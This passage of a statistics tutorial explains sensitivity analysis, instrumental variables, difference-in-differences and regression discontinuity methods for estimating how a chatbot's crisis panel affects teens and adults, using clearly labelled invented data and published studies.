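The imbalance δ equals the correlation between V and Ũ multiplied by sd(Ũ)/sd(V), where sd is the standard deviation, and the square of that correlation is R²_A. The impact γ is also a correlation, whose square is R²_Y, multiplied by the standard deviation of the remaining outcome and divided by that of the part of U that X and A don't predict. When we multiply γ by δ, the two standard deviations of U reduce to 1/√(1 − R²_A), which gives

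|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_A / (1 − R²_A)) × sd(Y residual) / sd(A residual).

The Y residual here is what remains of the outcome after X *and* A.

We can check the formula on the invented teens by treating risk as the missing confounder. Risk explains 19.05% of the variation in who got the panel and 7.12% of the remaining variation in the outcome. With risk omitted, the ratio of standard deviations is 0.87. The formula gives √(0.0712 × 0.1905/0.8095) × 0.87 = 0.113, or 11.3 points. Apart from rounding, this equals the difference between the raw comparison of +7.1 and the risk-adjusted estimate of −4.1.

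*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to partially linear models, where U can stand for any number of confounders acting in any way. The formula then has an extra factor between −1 and 1, the correlation between the errors from omitting U in the outcome model and those in the intervention model. Without that factor, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the bias, which can be much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, U explains all the remaining variation in both intervention and outcome but causes no bias, because the intervention depends on U² and the outcome on U, and the two are uncorrelated.

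### Applying it to the two populations

Cinelli and Hazlett suggest reporting a robustness value, the share of both residual variations that a confounder would need to explain to bring the estimate to zero. For the invented estimates that leave risk out of the effect formula, the values are:

| Invented estimates with only population in the effect formula | Adults | Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect, in points | −7.9 | −4.1 |
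| sd(Y residual) / sd(A residual) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Share that would erase the estimate | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Share that would make it statistically non-significant | about 6.5% | about 3% |

For teens, √(0.043 × 0.043/0.957) × 0.93 is 0.041, or 4.1 points. For example, a habit shared by half the teens at each risk level would be a strong enough confounder to erase the estimate if it made the panel about 17 points more likely and another flagged message about 16 points less likely.

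Collecting more data would not raise the 4.3%, because the formula doesn't include sample size. To overturn the result, a confounder that explained all the remaining variation in the outcome would need to explain only 0.2% of the variation in who got the panel among teens, and 0.7% among adults.

The direction of the bias also matters. Unrecorded distress makes the panel look worse, so if that is the team's only worry, it can argue that −4.1 understates the benefit. A confounder that biases the estimate the other way, like the spare accounts, would have to outweigh distress to erase the benefit.

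The bound covers only the distance between the estimate and the coefficient that the same regression would give if the log recorded U, so it doesn't include the weighting error that made −7.9 and −4.1 differ.

For the AIPW averages, Chernozhukov and colleagues derive the same kind of bound with a different R²_A. Let P be the average of 1/(e(1 − e)) over accounts, which grows as assignment becomes more predictable. R²_A is 1 minus the ratio of P without U to P with U. The invented averages are both −6.0, with robustness values of 5.4% for adults and 5.5% for teens. The much larger gap between 7.9% and 4.3% came from the weights, so it doesn't show that the adult finding is inherently more robust to unrecorded confounding.

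### Comparing the missing confounder with recorded ones

Whether 4.3% is a lot depends on what confounders could plausibly be missing from the logs. One way to judge is benchmarking, which compares that figure with how much the recorded covariates explain.

Chernozhukov and colleagues did this for the effect of being eligible for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, on people's financial assets. The estimate from partially linear regression was $9,002, and it would remain significant if confounders explained less than 5.4% of each residual variation. The obvious worry was that employers who offer these plans also differ in how much they contribute. The researchers used the usual size of employer contributions to set R²_Y at about 4% and R²_A at about 3%, which allows a bias of up to $4,196. A confounder as strong as income could have overturned the result, but one a quarter as strong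 could not.

In the invented data, recording risk reduces the unexplained variance in which teens get the panel from 0.21 to 0.17. A second variable that removed the same amount, 0.04, would explain 0.04/0.17, or 23.5%, of what is left. The same calculation for the outcome gives 7.7%. A confounder as strong as risk could therefore bias the teen estimate by up to 14.3 points, far more than the estimate. One a quarter as strong could shift it by 3.2 points, which is not enough to erase it, but one a third as strong could shift it by 4.3, which is enough. A confounder somewhat less than half as strong as risk would not be enough to erase the adult estimate.

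Skipping the conversion can make a fragile result look robust. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect, a recorded covariate, and an unrecorded confounder exactly like the covariate. The estimated effect was 0.5. Using the covariate's R² values directly, as an informal benchmark, suggested that accounting for such a confounder would reduce the estimate only to 0.31. The proper calculation reduced it to zero, the true effect. Part of the error arises because omitting the confounder also distorts the covariate's apparent relationship with the outcome.

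Even a correct conversion is only as informative as the covariate used for comparison. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that weak covariates make a result look safe, and they decline to name a robustness value that is high enough in general. A chat log has hundreds of weak covariates. Showing that a confounder would have to be ten times as strong as browser type to overturn the result is not reassuring when the unrecorded variable is how close someone is to hurting themselves. The classifier's risk score is a more demanding benchmark, and the people who built the trigger are best placed to judge what information it could have used beyond that score.

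### When the confounding differs between populations

If unmeasured confounding shifts both populations' estimates by the same number of points, subtracting one estimate from the other removes the shift, so the estimated difference between the populations can be correct even if both estimates are biased.

In one check in *Varying impacts of letters of recommendation on college admissions* (2020), admissions staff at the University of California, Berkeley, re-read 10,000 randomly chosen applications without the letters of recommendation. The re-readers may have applied a different standard from the original readers, which would bias the estimated effect of the letters. The check relies on any such change being the same for every group of applicants, so that the estimated differences between groups are still correct.

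Safety interventions often lack this protection because companies use different triggering rules for different populations. Suppose a panel appears for adults only when a classifier finds signs of serious danger, but for teens after almost any mention of self-harm. As in the earlier example, having set a date raises the outcome by 20 points in both populations, and the log doesn't record it. Having set a date is 15 points more common in adult accounts with the panel than in similar adult accounts without it, but the difference is only 2 points for teens, because the teen rule hardly depends on it. The bias is therefore 3.0 points for adults and 0.4 for teens. If the true effect is −6 points in both populations, the estimates are −3.0 for adults and −5.6 for teens, and the panel seems almost twice as effective for teens.

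Under some conditions, an interaction can be more trustworthy than the effects behind it. *Robustness of Measures of Interaction to Unmeasured Confounding* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele, 2012) gives conditions under which the data identify an interaction despite unmeasured confounding. A related result by VanderWeele and co-authors shows that if two independent factors have a nonzero estimated interaction, either they really interact or one of them interacts with the unmeasured confounder. Separate triggering rules break this independence, because being a teen then changes the chance of getting the panel. In the example just given, a gap appears although neither kind of interaction exists.

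An analyst can bound the bias in a difference by bounding the bias in each population and adding the worst cases. Suppose that in each invented population, a confounder could explain up to 1% of the residual variation in both the treatment and the outcome. The bias could then be as large as 1.0 point for adults and 0.9 for teens, in either direction, so the true gap could be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.7 points, compared with the estimated 3.8. Confounders that explained 2.0% and pushed the two estimates in opposite directions could erase the gap. The difference is therefore easier to overturn than either effect alone, since erasing those would take confounders that explained 7.9% and 4.3%.

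The biases in the two populations may not plausibly run in opposite directions. If distress is the only concern, both biases make the panel look worse, so they partly cancel when the effects are compared. With the same 1% limit, the gap would be between 2.8 and 4.7 points. Before using this narrower range, the team should use the triggering rules to justify assuming that the biases run in the same direction.

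Unrecorded confounding can hide a real difference between populations as well as create a false one. *Varying impacts of letters of recommendation on college admissions* found no clear difference in the effect of letters between applicants from underrepresented minorities and other applicants. Under the worst-case method, the difference could be anywhere from −12 to +8.2 percentage points if unrecorded factors changed an applicant's odds of submitting a letter by about 10%.

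When an effect is expressed as a ratio, researchers often report an E-value, the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the result. *Progression-free survival outcomes of PARP inhibitors in ovarian cancer* reports an E-value of 3.5 for an interaction between a cancer drug and patients' physiological vulnerability. It adds that the confounder's imbalance would also have to be related to both the treatment and the vulnerability.

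### Rosenbaum's Γ

Paul Rosenbaum's method for matched pairs uses odds instead of shares of variation. The analyst pairs each account that had no panel with a similar account that had one. If assignment is as good as random given X, each account in a pair was equally likely to be the one with the panel. Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of getting the panel may differ between two accounts with the same X. The chance that a given account in a pair was the one with the panel therefore lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ), or between one third and two thirds when Γ is 2.

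Suppose the 1,000 invented high-risk teens without the panel are each paired with one of 1,000 who had it. Only pairs in which exactly one account sends another flagged message are informative. On average there are 460 such pairs, and in 280 of them the account without the panel sends the message. If the panel had no effect and Γ were 1, we would expect 230, so 280 is strong evidence of a benefit. If Γ were 1.33, confounding alone could raise the expected number to about 263, and 280 would be only just significant in a one-sided 5% test. The finding therefore remains significant up to a Γ of about 1.33.

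For high-risk adults, with 5,000 pairs and the same true effect, the result holds up to about 1.45. The two limits differ only because the numbers of pairs differ. With unlimited data, both would approach 280/180, or 1.56, so comparing them does not test whether the effect differs between the groups.

Published limits are often in this range. *Impact of an HIV Prevention Intervention on Condom Use*, a study of long-distance truckers in India, found that its main result would hold even if unrecorded factors raised the odds of exposure to the programme by up to 30%. Findings about effect modification can be more fragile. In *Discovering Effect Modification and Randomization Inference in Air Pollution Studies* (2018), the evidence that the effect varied between subgroups held only if unrecorded factors raised the odds of exposure by no more than about 7% (Γ ≈ 1.07).

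Effect modification can also strengthen the evidence that an intervention has any effect, since larger effects can withstand more confounding. For low-risk accounts in the invented data, the limit on that confounding is only 1.28, even with unlimited data. Lee, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *A powerful approach to the study of moderate effect modification*, test several subgroups together to find those where the evidence is least sensitive to confounding, correcting for the number of subgroups tested. *A subgroup-aware scoring approach to the study of effect modification* (2024) warns that this method's test statistics can treat a large effect in one subgroup as outliers, which can make the result look much more sensitive to confounding than it is.

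Γ has a weakness because it must cover even the most extreme pair of accounts. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe a normally distributed confounder that barely changes most people's chance of treatment. A few people have extreme values, so the true Γ is infinite, but R²_A for the average effect is only about 0.25%. Γ suits a trigger whose engineers can state a maximum influence for anything outside X. The R² bound is better when a confounder could matter a lot for a few accounts and little for the rest. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (Heng and Small, 2020) refines Γ for unrecorded variables that interact with recorded ones, as when severity affects the trigger for adults but not for teens.

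### Looking for confounding with negative controls

The bounds show how much confounding a finding could withstand, and a negative control can help detect whether confounding is present. This means repeating the analysis on an outcome or period that the intervention can't have affected, so any estimated effect must be bias or chance.

According to *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a good control outcome must not be affected by the intervention and must depend on the same unrecorded characteristics as the real outcome. Lin and colleagues used such controls on language models that play chatbot users. They gave the model the same short description of a person under each intervention, then asked about fixed traits such as race. The answers shifted with the intervention, so the simulated people were no longer the same, which shows that using simulated users doesn't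 automatically avoid confounding. Lin and colleagues also warn that a control only weakly related to the unrecorded characteristics makes the bias look smaller than it is. A failed card payment in a chat log would therefore be a poor control, because it probably has little to do with distress.

A better test is possible if the company ran its trigger silently before launch, recording when a panel would have appeared without showing one. The analyst can proceed as follows:

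1. Set A to 1 if the silent trigger fired at the start of follow-up and 0 if it didn't. Keep the same X, populations and seven-day outcome as in the real analysis.
2. Fit e(X) and the outcome models again on these data, with the same learners and cross-fitting, and average the AIPW scores in each population.
3. Test both averages and the difference between them against zero, since nobody saw a panel.

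Suppose the result is +3.0 points for adults and +0.4 for teens, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.6. The difference of 2.6 points is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The adult trigger evidently depends on something that X does not capture, and the team should expect a false gap of about this size after launch if the confounding stays the same.

Without a silent run, the analyst can use flagged messages from the week before follow-up as the outcome, since the panel can't have affected them, and leave that week's history out of X. But if the real trigger uses that week's messages, the test will fail even when the full X is adequate. The outcome should then be something the trigger doesn't use, such as activity at night.

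Passing a check on an unrelated outcome means little if the estimate is imprecise. *Inotropes and mortality in patients with cardiogenic shock*, a Swedish study of heart drugs, used stroke as the unrelated outcome. It found no significant association at 30 days, with a hazard ratio (a ratio of event rates) of 1.0, but the 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 198, which is compatible with almost any amount of bias. For a panel with an estimated effect of −4 points, a useful pass would have an interval of perhaps −0.5 to +0.5 points in each population.

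Passing a negative-control test, even with a precise estimate, can't rule out unmeasured confounding, as Cinelli and Hazlett stress. A control based on the previous week's messages can't reveal a crisis that began this morning. A silent run covers such crises, but the company may have changed the trigger since then, and users may have learned which words bring up the panel and started to avoid them. The control can also be more sensitive in one population than in the other. If the classifier misses many Portuguese messages that it should flag, the control estimate for Portuguese will look close to zero however strong the confounding is.

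## Using rollouts, thresholds and chance variation when confounders are missing

A user may see a crisis panel partly because they are distressed and partly because an engineer switched on a new trigger for a random half of all accounts that week. Distress also affects what the user does next, while the random assignment has no direct effect on it. Partially linear regression and structural mean models can both rely only on the variation from random assignment, so missing confounders no longer bias the estimate. This requires other assumptions, and the estimate usually covers fewer users.

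### Randomised rollout buckets

In a new invented example, a company moves a random half of its adult accounts into a rollout bucket with a more sensitive trigger. Let Z be 1 for accounts in that bucket and 0 for the rest. Among accounts that qualify for the study, 20% see the panel under the old trigger and 70% under the new one. The share that sends a further flagged message within seven days is 25% under the old trigger and 22% under the new one. If the new trigger affects users only by showing more panels, the extra panels must explain the whole drop:

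(22% − 25%) / (0.70 − 0.20) = −3 / 0.5 = −6 points.

Statisticians call Z an instrument. *Constrained Design of a Binary Instrument in a Partially Linear Model* (Morrison, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) lists three conditions for an instrument: it must change who gets the intervention, be independent of the potential outcomes given X, and affect the outcome only through the intervention. Analysts can confirm the first from the log, and randomisation guarantees the second. The third, the exclusion restriction, fails if a bucket also comes with another change, such as a gentler model. One check is to compare accounts whose scores are too low for a panel under either trigger, since their outcomes should be the same in both buckets.

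A small change in exposure magnifies both noise and bias in the estimate. Suppose the teen trigger was already sensitive, so the rollout raises teen exposure only from 60% to 80%, and the teen outcome falls from 20% to 19%. The estimated effect for teens is −1 / 0.2, or −5 points. With 10,000 accounts in each bucket of each population, the standard errors are about 1.2 points for adults and 2.8 for teens, so the 1-point gap between the populations has a standard error of about 3. If the rollout bucket also had a gentler model that lowered everyone's outcome by 0.5 points, the estimates would be off by 1.0 point for adults and 2.5 for teens, creating a false gap of 1.5 points.

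### Whose effect is the −6?

The usual answer assumes monotonicity, which means that anyone who would see the panel under the old trigger would also see it under the new one. Adults then fall into three groups: 20% see the panel under either trigger, 30% see it under neither, and 50% see it only under the new one. The last group are called compliers, and −6 is the average effect among them. The buckets provide no information about the effect on the 20% who always see the panel, who are probably in the most danger.

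A structural mean model gives a different answer, and Robins introduced these models for just this kind of imperfect compliance. The model is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1, Z, X] = ψ0 + ψ1·S,

and its key assumption is that Z doesn't appear on the right-hand side. G-estimation then looks for the coefficients that make H(ψ) = Y − A(ψ0 + ψ1·S) unrelated to Z, where earlier it had to be unrelated to A. At −6 points for adults, the average H is 25 + 0.2 × 6 = 26.2% in the old bucket and 22 + 0.7 × 6 = 26.2% in the new one. Under this model, −6 is the average effect among *everyone* who got a panel, and 26.2% is the rate the company would see with no panels at all.

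If monotonicity also holds, the two answers agree only when the panel works equally well on compliers and on people who always see it. Suppose it lowers the outcome by 6 points for compliers and by 10 for people who always see it. The average effect among recipients is −10 in the old bucket and −7.1 in the new one, while the estimate is still −6. The complier reading is therefore safer for a trigger that the company has just made more sensitive. *Double Machine Learning of Continuous Treatment Effects with Additive Instrumental Variables* (Chen, Zhang and Cui, 2026) describes a third reading. If the bucket raises exposure by the same amount regardless of a user's unrecorded state, the estimate can be the average effect in the whole population. A trigger that reacts to distress is unlikely to meet that condition.

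Monotonicity can fail too. A rebuilt classifier might add a panel for 55% of accounts and remove it for 5%. If the panel's effect is −6 points for the first group and −20 for the second, the estimate is (0.55 × −6 + 0.05 × 20) / 0.5, or −4.6, which is neither group's effect. With software, unlike with patients, the company can check for this by running both triggers silently on every message. It can then keep only the accounts on which the triggers disagree and compare the buckets directly, as in an ordinary experiment. The company still needs an instrument when users themselves choose, for example when it invites a random half of them to add a trusted contact.

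### The partially linear version

Scheidegger, Guo and Bühlmann (2026), in *Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Efficient Instruments and Machine Learning*, study the model

Y = τ(X)A + g(X) + ε,

in which ε may be related to A but averages zero for every combination of Z and X. Let r(X) be the probability of being in the rollout bucket. For a constant effect,

θ = E[(Z − r(X))(Y − m(X))] / E[(Z − r(X))(A − e(X))].

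This is Robinson's regression with the bucket residual as the multiplier instead of the intervention residual. To compare two populations, the analyst solves

Σ (Z − r(X))·[Y − m(X) − (β0 + β1·S)(A − e(X))] = 0

twice, once with the sum over all accounts and once with the sum over teens. Here m and e are averages over both buckets, and cross-fitting works as before.

Leaving risk out of the effect formula can again create a false gap between populations. The weight on each kind of account is now r(X)(1 − r(X)) times its share of compliers. In the original invented example, if the new trigger mainly adds high-risk adults and low-risk teens, the adult coefficient will be close to −10 and the teen coefficient close to −2, even though the panel works identically in both populations.

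When the instrument barely changes exposure, ordinary confidence intervals can be badly wrong. Scheidegger and colleagues construct more robust intervals, available in their R package IVDML. The package also lets the effect vary smoothly with a continuous characteristic, such as account age. Two buckets are not enough to estimate the effect of a continuous dose at every level. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some dose must be equally common in both buckets, so the buckets provide no variation for estimating the effect at that dose. Three or more buckets can avoid this problem.

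### Staged launches and parallel trends

Companies often launch a feature country by country, and seldom pick the countries at random. An analyst can still use the launch dates by comparing changes over time. Let Y0 be the outcome before the launch, Y1 the outcome after it, and A = 1 for accounts in launch countries. The parallel-trends assumption is

E[Y1(0) − Y0 | A = 1, X] = E[Y1(0) − Y0 | A = 0, X],

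where Y1(0) is the later outcome without the launch. Unrecorded differences between countries do no harm if they shift the outcome by the same amount in both periods.

| Invented group | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, launch countries | 26% | 22% | −4 |
| Adults, other countries | 20% | 21% | +1 |
| Teens, launch countries | 20% | 18% | −2 |
| Teens, other countries | 15% | 17% | +2 |

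The estimated effect is −5 points for adults and −4 for teens. Comparing only the later rates would have made the panel appear to raise the outcome by 1 point in both groups.

With many covariates, the analyst can use an equation from Dukes, Shahn and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences for Heterogeneous Effects of General Treatment Strategies*. With μ(X) as the average change among untreated accounts with characteristics X, it is

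Σ q(S)·{ [(A − e(X)) / (1 − e(X))]·[Y1 − Y0 − μ(X)] − A(ψ0 + ψ1·S) } = 0,

where q(S) is 1 in one equation and S in the other. The estimates are consistent if either e or μ is right. They describe the average effect among treated accounts in each population, and every treated account counts equally. An analyst can therefore adjust for risk in e and μ but leave it out of the effect formula, without the weighting error that gave −7.9 and −4.1. Teens and adults in the launch countries may still have different mixtures of risk.

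For features that switch on and off, *Structural Nested Mean Models Under Parallel Trends Assumptions* (Shahn, Dukes and colleagues, 2022) extends the models for repeated interventions. The analyst again removes the effects of the current and later interventions from the outcomes. G-estimation then requires the *change* in the adjusted outcome from one period to the next to be unrelated to the current intervention, given the history so far.

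Shahn and colleagues compare a country that launches the panel with countries that had the same history up to the launch date, whether or not those countries launch later. A common alternative compares it only with countries that never launch during the study. If the company launches wherever flagged messages are rising, those are the countries where flagged messages never rose, so the comparison makes the panel look worse than it is.

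The effect's dependence on a modifier may change between launches. Dukes and colleagues studied how expanding Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, changed the share of low-income adults without insurance. For states that expanded in 2014, the estimated reduction by 2015 was 4.1 percentage points in counties with 5% unemployment and 5.6 in counties with 9%. For states that expanded in 2015, the estimated reduction by 2016 was 3.3 points at 5% unemployment and 2.0 at 9%. The reduction therefore increased with unemployment in the first launch but decreased with it in the second, so an analyst who studied only one would have been wrong about the direction in the other.

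### What breaks parallel trends

The assumption fails if a model update reaches the launch countries in the same week as the panel, or if a suicide in one of those countries is widely reported, because the estimate then includes that event's effect. Even an update that reaches every country at once can break it. If the update cuts every group's rate by a tenth, the adult rate falls 2.6 points from 26% in launch countries and 2.0 points from 20% elsewhere, and the panel's estimated effect wrongly includes the extra 0.6 points. The estimated difference between populations stays unbiased only if such an event shifts the teen and adult estimates equally, and news about a teenager's death probably wouldn't.

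States that expanded Medicaid were also more likely to raise the minimum wage later, so Shahn and colleagues suggest treating the two policies as a joint intervention and estimating the effect of expanding Medicaid without raising the minimum wage. A company could treat the panel and the model update the same way, but only if some countries received one without the other. If both always arrive on the same day, no analysis of these launches can separate their effects.

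Parallel trends is a poor assumption for a trigger that reacts to an account's own recent messages. Suppose everyone who sent a flagged message last week gets a panel and nobody else does. Without panels, 40% of the first group and 10% of the second would send a flagged message this week. If the panel has no effect, the first group's rate falls from 100% to 40% and the second group's rises from 0% to 10%, so the panel appears to lower the rate by 70 percentage points. Adding last week's outcome to the covariates doesn't solve the problem because, as Shahn and colleagues point out, parallel trends then becomes the same assumption as no unmeasured confounding. For the same reason, the method can't show how the effect varies with the latest outcome.

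The simplest check is a negative control: the same analysis on the weeks before the launch should give zero for teens and for adults.

A similar method compares each user with themselves. Clarke and Polselli (2024), in *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Models with Fixed Effects*, add an unrecorded stable trait, such as long-standing loneliness, to partially linear regression. They remove it by subtracting the user's previous record or average from each record. This doesn't remove bias from recent changes, such as a bereavement last week. The method also requires that earlier interventions and outcomes don't change the covariates, and a risk score that falls after a panel violates this requirement. Clarke and Polselli note that if the effect depends on the hidden trait, the estimate applies only to populations with the same distribution of that trait. This seriously limits comparisons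 between teens and adults.

### Just above and just below a cut-off

Although a fixed rule leaves no overlap, accounts at 0.651 and 0.649 probably differ very little if the cut-off c is 0.65. The assumption is continuity: without the panel, the average outcome would not jump at c, and neither would it with the panel. The analyst keeps only accounts with scores near c and fits

Y = a0 + a1·S + (β0 + β1·S)A + slopes + ε,

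where the slopes are straight lines in the score, separate for each population and each side of c. These lines take the place of the unrestricted g. The coefficient β1 is the difference between the teen and adult effects *at the cut-off*.

Some accounts above c miss the panel, for example because they saw one an hour ago. The analyst can then use being above c as an instrument, and the estimate describes compliers at c. This is a fuzzy regression discontinuity design. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) used it on 412 million Facebook comments to estimate how automatic moderation affects discussion threads and the people whose comments it acts on.

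Such designs need large logs. If 3% of 40,000 accounts have scores close enough to c, with 600 on each side, a simple comparison of averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Allowing for slopes roughly doubles the standard error to 5 points.

Different cut-offs make two populations hard to compare. Suppose the panel's effect in points is −10 times the score for everyone, and the cut-off is 0.8 for adults and 0.5 for teens. The estimates are −8 for adults and −5 for teens, because the adult estimate describes people in more danger. A common cut-off helps only if a score of 0.65 means the same thing in both populations, and it may mean something different in Portuguese if the classifier was trained mostly on English.

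A rule with several inputs creates a subtler version of the problem. Suppose the panel appears after either a severe message in a quiet week or a moderate message in a bad week, so an account can be borderline in either kind of week. If the effect is −10 points for borderline accounts in quiet weeks and −4 for those in bad weeks, and the quiet-week accounts make up 80% of borderline adults but 30% of borderline teens, the average effect is −8.8 points for adults and −5.8 for teens. The rule and the panel are the same for everyone, so the averages differ only because the scores are distributed differently in the two groups.

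If ChatGPT also moves a conversation to a safer model at the cut-off c, the estimate combines the effects of both measures. If users learn which words bring up the panel and avoid them, unusually many accounts may have scores just below c. Characteristics from before the message, such as account age, shouldn't jump at c, and the outcome shouldn't jump at a made-up cut-off where no panel starts to appear.

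### Treating the algorithm as an experiment

It is hard to find the accounts near the boundary when a rule has many inputs. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, solve this by running the decision algorithm on slightly altered copies of each case. Their method requires the analyst to have the algorithm that was in use at the time. The steps are:

1. Put the algorithm's numerical inputs on a common scale and choose a small radius.
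2. For each account, draw many random points within that radius and run the algorithm on each.
3. Average the resulting probabilities of a panel. Narita and Yata call this the approximate propensity score, p.
4. Keep the accounts with p strictly between 0 and 1. Regress the outcome on the intervention, with p as a control and the algorithm's decision Z as the instrument.
5. Repeat with several radii and check that the estimate is stable.

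With a single score, a cut-off of 0.65 and a radius of 0.05, an account scoring 0.66 has a p of 0.6 and stays in the analysis, while an account scoring 0.90 has a p of 1 and drops out. To compare populations, an analyst can add S and S·p as controls and S·A as a second intervention variable, with S·Z as its instrument. The method works for fixed rules and for algorithms that randomise some decisions. It identifies an average effect among compliers where p is between 0 and 1, so the warning about different kinds of borderline user applies in full.

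Narita and Yata applied the method to pandemic relief funding that American hospitals received under a formula based on their characteristics. Ordinary regression suggested that each extra $1 million let a hospital accommodate 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. With p as a control, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 *fewer* patients, and Narita and Yata concluded that the money had little or no effect. They found no clear differences in the effect between groups of hospitals.

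For a crisis panel, the method suits a final rule that combines numbers, such as a risk score and the time since the last panel. The method is harder to apply to the text itself, because a random point near a message's embedding may not correspond to anything a person could write.

### When the model's own sampling decides

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one user's request and answer a nearly identical one from another user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this as a natural experiment and finds that refusals make users less likely to write again for about half of the models he could measure precisely. Here A is 1 if the first reply is a refusal, and Y is 1 if the user writes again. X contains an embedding of the user's first message and a moderation score, which measures how risky the message looks.

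As in ordinary adjustment, we assume that A is as good as random given X, but here we have a concrete reason to believe it. If two people send exactly the same text in the same context, only random sampling determines which of them gets the refusal. Kireyev found such exact duplicates in public logs and used AIPW to estimate the average effect among refused conversations. To compare populations, an analyst can use the earlier g-estimation equation with ψ0 + ψ1·S as the effect.

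The argument weakens as the prompts become less alike. A model may react to a writing style, or to a sign of an attempted jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its safeguards), that the embedding doesn't capture. The context must match too. If the model's context includes notes about one user's earlier signs of risk, two identical messages no longer have the same chance of a refusal. In one of Kireyev's datasets, users could change how random the model's answers were, but the log didn't record the setting. People who change this setting may also be more persistent.

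Some failures are visible in the log. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that too few comparable answered prompts remained for a precise estimate. A comparison of languages would have the same problem if a model refused only some borderline requests in English but all of them in Portuguese. Some users also resend a request after a refusal. The outcome then counts their retries as continued engagement, so an analyst should read what people write after a refusal. Matching refused prompts only with answered prompts from other users also prevents one persistent person from supplying both sides of a pair.

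### Adding a little randomness on purpose

A company can deliberately introduce chance into who gets an intervention. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) describes a compromise between helping the people who seem to need it most and learning whether the help works. The highest-ranked people get the intervention, the lowest-ranked don't, and chance decides for those in the middle.

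For a panel, the company could draw each account's threshold at random between 0.60 and 0.70. An account with a score of 0.66 then has a 60% chance of getting the panel, so the company knows e(X) exactly. A range covers more kinds of user than a single cut-off, and using the same range for teens and adults ensures that both estimates cover the same scores. The company should draw the threshold once per account and store it. If it drew a new threshold for every message, people who write more would be more likely to see a panel.

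Morrison and colleagues show how to choose assignment probabilities when people can override their assignment. If outcomes are equally noisy and there are no other constraints, the most precise design in their partially linear model brings everyone's final chance of treatment as close as possible to one half. In the rollout example, 20% of adults see the panel anyway and another 50% see it only if they are in the new bucket. The most precise design therefore puts 60% of adults in that bucket, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. The company can get these shares from a pilot before any outcomes are available.

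Their method can also include ethical limits. In an example based on 7,281 emergency admissions, the design assigns some suggestions of intensive care at random, and doctors can overrule them. One limit is that a sicker patient can't have a lower chance of that suggestion than a healthier one. In partly simulated data, the method gave much more precise estimates than a fixed threshold.

The ethical objection to randomising a safety intervention is that the company withholds protection from someone it has reason to worry about. Kireyev notes that an experiment on refusals means deliberately answering risky requests that the policy would have refused. A defender can reply that people just below any cut-off already go without the panel, and that nobody learns anything from withholding it. This reply is strongest if the company set the cut-off where it was unsure whether the panel does more good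 than harm. It is weaker if the company chose the cut-off to limit false alarms or the load on helplines. Someone with a borderline score can still be in serious danger, and teenagers may be unable to give meaningful consent.

A company can reduce the objection by randomising only below the current cut-off. If it draws thresholds between 0.55 and 0.65, everyone who gets a panel today still gets one, and some people with lower scores get one too. However, more people see unnecessary panels, and the results describe only those lower-risk users. Comparing populations also requires many accounts. In the earlier example, detecting a 3-point difference took about 41,000, so if 3% of accounts fall in the range, the company needs about 1.4 million in total.

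The company could also show every borderline user a panel and randomise its wording, perhaps between a phone number and an offer to start a text chat. Nobody goes without help, and the company can learn whether teens respond better to one version and adults to the other. This experiment can't show whether either version is better than no panel.

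## How such estimates have fared on real platforms

Researchers can test these methods by running an experiment and a log analysis on the same intervention and comparing the answers. Robert LaLonde did this for a job-training programme in 1986, and others have since done it for adverts and software features. The comparisons show how often adjusting for a long list of recorded variables is enough to match the experiment, although none of these interventions was a crisis panel.

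### Adverts at Facebook

The largest comparison, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), analysed 663 randomised advertising experiments with a median of about 7 million users. Each experiment had a random control group that could not see the advert. The other users were eligible to see it, and in the median experiment 77% of them did. The experimental estimate is the difference in outcomes between the two groups divided by the share of eligible users who saw the advert, the same calculation as for a rollout bucket.

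The researchers then tried to recover the same effect without the control group, by comparing eligible users who saw the advert with eligible users who didn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, recent activity, earlier purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how likely each user was to respond. One method grouped users with similar propensity scores. The other was double machine learning, with deep neural networks for the nuisance functions and three-fold cross-fitting. It used AIPW to estimate the average effect among people who saw the advert, so the weighting error of a partially linear regression can't explain the results.

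Each effect in the table is a lift, the percentage by which the advert raised the outcome among people who saw it. The last column is the median distance between the double machine learning estimate and the experimental one.

| Type of outcome | Median lift, experiment | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, propensity score groups | Median error of double machine learning, in points of lift |
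|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 |

Adjustment with double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison did in about four out of five cases. But it removed at least 80% of the bias for only 20% of early outcomes, 42% of middle ones and 31% of late ones. About three quarters of its estimates still differed significantly from the experimental result.

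The errors also varied greatly between campaigns. Among the tenth of early outcomes with the largest true lifts, the median true lift was 235%, while the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ran from −84% to +1,634%. An advertiser could still have compared campaigns if every estimate had been too high by a similar amount, but the errors were too uneven for that. The biases for teens and adults who see the same panel may well be more alike, because campaigns differ in more ways than those two populations do, but Gordon and colleagues didn't compare groups of users within a campaign.

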